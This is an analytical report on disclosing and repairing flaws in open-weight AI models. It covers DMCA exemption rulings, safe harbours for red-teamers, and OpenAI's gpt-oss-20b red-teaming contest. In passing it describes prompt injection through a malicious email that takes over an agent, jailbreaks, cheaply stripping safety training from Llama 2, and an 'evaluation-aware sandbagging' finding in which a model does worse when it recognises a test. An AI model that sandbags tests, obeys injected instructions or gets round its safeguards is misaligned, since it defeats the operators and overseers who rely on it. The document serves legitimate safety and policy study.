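If 1,000 people run a model with a flaw that lets a malicious email take over their agent, and 900 of them install a repaired version, about nine-tenths of the danger is gone. But suppose the flaw instead lets the person running the model get help with a weapon, and one of the 1,000 wants that help. Nobody is safer if the other 999 update, because the one dangerous user has no reason to install the repair.

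Like the malicious email, most of the failures described earlier in judges, agents and coding assistants harm the operators, who lose money, data or working software and so have a reason to install a repair. Casper and colleagues give a grim example of a flaw that operators have no reason to repair. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and updating the original models will not stop the people who use the modified ones.

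The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had made much the same distinction two years earlier. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open-weight models, describes flaws that a model's deployer does not want as easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

A lender whose model wrongly approves loans loses its own money and will probably update the model. If the model wrongly rejects people, the applicants bear most of the harm but can't install the update themselves. A repair may then depend on complaints, regulation or publicity, and a published flaw report can help with all of these.

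### Whether openness favours attackers

For jailbreaks and prompt injection, Zingg and colleagues conclude that "the scale tips in favor of the adversary", citing the difficulty of patching and the harm to third parties. An attacker who finds a working method can keep using it on the old weights, where nobody can monitor or stop them. Zingg and colleagues add that finding a vulnerability mainly takes computing power, which attackers may have more reason to pay for.

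The conclusion is convincing for deliberate misuse, but it is a much stronger reason for caution about releasing weights than for keeping quiet about flaws in weights that are already public. NTIA cites an experiment in which removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. Someone who can do that gains little from reading about another way to get past the model's refusals.

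This argument is less convincing for prompt injection, because the victim is usually the person running the model, and an update protects them. An operator can also limit what an agent can do, as Mistral did with Le Chat. Attackers who studied the old weights may still find new methods, but they can't force their victims to keep using those weights.

The claim about computing power is plausible, though Zingg and colleagues do not measure how much either side uses. The attacks on KataGo took only a small fraction of the computation used to train it, but the people who ran them were researchers who published the results and allowed Wu to use them.

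Zingg and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what is known about the vulnerabilities of language models came from research on open weights and was then applied to closed models. Finding a flaw in an open model may therefore mostly benefit other models, including closed ones that their developers can repair for every user at once. A comparison of attackers and defenders for a single open model omits this benefit. Zingg and colleagues advise users to choose a level of openness that suits their needs, and do not recommend closing models. They expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change if better repair methods appear.

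NTIA, like Casper and colleagues, says that open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals study safety without a model of their own. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent research possible on a model close to the frontier. According to NTIA, reports from outside auditors can help developers improve a model's next version and alert other developers to the same weakness. NTIA also warns that experiments on open models can show attackers how to exploit closed ones.

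### Finding flaws before release

NTIA had to advise the president on whether to restrict open-weight models. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted, but did not rule out a future need for them. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to restrict access if necessary.

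The report acknowledges that the weakness of this plan is its timing. Evidence that a model is dangerous might appear only after its release, when a restriction can't remove the copies. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and no single party has control.

NTIA points out that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown demands have more effect. If cloud companies refused to host it, a model as large as Kimi K3 would be harder to keep running than a small model on a laptop. But a government or a large criminal group could still buy the machines to run it.

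Casper and colleagues include staged release among their open technical problems. A developer first gives people partial access, for example through an API, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only later. NTIA describes a version in which vetted researchers get the weights before the public does. If someone reports a flaw at this stage, the developer can still change the model before everybody downloads it. Staged release delays access for honest users. The developer also has to choose who gets early access, and may leave out the independent testers most likely to look for flaws in unexpected places.

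### Licences and copyright law

Anyone who downloads a model takes on its licence. Licences vary widely, according to NTIA. Some limit how people may use or share the model, occasionally through ethical rules, and these limits can be hard to enforce. A developer can't see what happens on somebody else's computer, so private tests are unlikely to cause a dispute. Publishing an altered copy as proof of a flaw is more likely to cause one, because others can see it and the licence may restrict redistribution. Researchers can often avoid the problem by publishing their measurements and describing the change while keeping the altered weights private.

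Zingg and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sometimes reduces the obligations on models released under an open-source licence. This is meant to encourage openness, but it could mean that open models receive less scrutiny.

Researchers in the United States have also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Congress created this process as a "fail-safe" for lawful uses that the ban might block, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024).

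An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but it was unclear whether it covered tests for problems such as discrimination. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Academic researchers, the bug-reporting company HackerOne and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council supported a wider version covering "trustworthiness" in general. Opponents, including a software trade association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, argued that the proposal was too broad and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service.

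The Register recommended refusing the exemption. The reasons appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which found that Section 1201 probably did not forbid the research in the first place. It considered three kinds of barrier on hosted services:

- **Accounts.** Logging in with a valid password is not circumvention under most court rulings, even if the user opened the account after a ban or breaks the terms of service. Hacking the login system could be.
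- **Rate limits.** These require users to slow down, and a program that waits before trying again is complying with them.
- **Safeguards in the model or its filters.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts passes through them, so they do not control access in the sense the law requires. The system also handles an adversarial prompt in the same way as any other.

The Register also doubted that a legal claim over fine-tuning would succeed, partly because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training. It was not even clear that copyright protects the models.

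The Register limited the analysis to hosted services because the supporters had given no example of the law hindering research on open-weight models. In fact, one of the supporters' own sources reported that independent researchers concentrated their testing on Meta's open models because they could run them locally without risking their accounts.

The Librarian accepted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that NTIA had favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* is more positive about the outcome, because the Hacking Policy Council had wanted confirmation that these research methods do not violate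 Section 1201.

That reading is fair, but the Register stressed that the finding rested on a thin record and was not an endorsement of breaking a service's terms. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and an exemption would not have prevented either.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review, so the exemption for security research should continue. The first comments on ten groups of new or disputed proposals are due on December 7, 2026, and the new three-year period begins in October 2027.

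### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

Contracts and account bans are the main obstacles to research on hosted services, so some researchers have asked the companies for protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues published in March 2024, proposes that companies commit to not suing people who test their models in good faith and to protecting those people's accounts. The second commitment matters because, as the paper points out, legal protection alone doesn't stop a company from suspending an account.

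The Copyright Office's record contains examples of such suspensions. The image service Midjourney banned an artist investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. The artist opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding the fees. A research team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated attacks led to suspensions. The Register noted that neither case showed that fear of Section 1201 had stopped any research.

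A safe harbour protects researchers but does not get their findings to everyone who can act on them. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and other colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to all the developers and users they may affect. The shared system is the most valuable part for open-weight models, because one flaw can affect many derived models whose makers the original developer does not know. It would also be hard to run, because a report sent to thousands of people is nearly public and the system could not keep an attack secret for long.

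In a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants attacked a version of the open model OLMo that used a separate open model as its guardrail, and a panel of judges assessed their flaw reports. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes two ways of submitting a report, through a website or through Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Safety Institute. The website was easier to use, but Inspect could run tests automatically, which was a large advantage for those who learned it.

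Company programmes for closed models can be much more secretive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened to applications in April 2026, offers $25,000 for the first single prompt that gets the model to answer five biology safety questions. Only people OpenAI has vetted can take part, and a confidentiality agreement covers all their prompts and findings. This precaution is reasonable when the company can repair its service before others learn of the flaw, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the repair worked or testing other models for the same problem.

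### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI took a more open approach with gpt-oss, launching a public contest to find new flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, the day it released the models. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data science competition site. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming* puts the prize fund at $500,000. The smaller model was practical because it runs on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had attacked itself before release, needs 80 gigabytes.

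Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* reports that teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry each, and that ten winners would receive $50,000 apiece. According to an event listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team could report up to five separate issues, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. It also had to explain its strategy, tools and threat analysis, and upload its findings as data files in a standard format. Such an entry is close to the kind of shareable report that Longpre and colleagues had proposed. It suits an open-weight model particularly well, because anyone can reproduce a finding years later.

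More than 5,900 people took part and the organisers ranked more than 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich. Teams had at most five people, so 600 teams could include only about 3,000, and many of those who signed up probably never submitted anything.

Entrants have described several kinds of flaw. The Munich team, led by Shuo Chen, finished in the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. The blogger ndurner reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* receiving an honourable mention for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model does worse when it appears to recognise a test. In the same entry, ndurner also found that gpt-oss-20b did not reliably follow the order of priority among its instructions. This matters to anyone who builds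 a product on the model, because their standing instructions are supposed to outrank a user's.

Holistic AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI, was among the ten winners. In its announcement, the company argues for testing whole agent systems as well as the models inside them. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the leaks from Le Chat support it. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner reports that the contest ended with a symposium where winners presented their work after talks by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

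In an early commentary, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) describes the contest as a new stage in how companies evaluate models alongside rapid product releases. Because the contest began on the day of release, no finding could change the weights that people were already downloading. OpenAI could use the results only for later models, for filters, or for advice to people running gpt-oss.

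It is unclear whether OpenAI did so. The winners' announcements describe flaws and methods, but a prize shows only that the judges valued a finding, not that anyone repaired the flaw. Researchers could look for an effect by running the published attacks, and new variants of them, on gpt-oss-20b and on a later open-weight model from OpenAI. If the later model withstood both, the contest might still not be the reason, because OpenAI also does its own testing.
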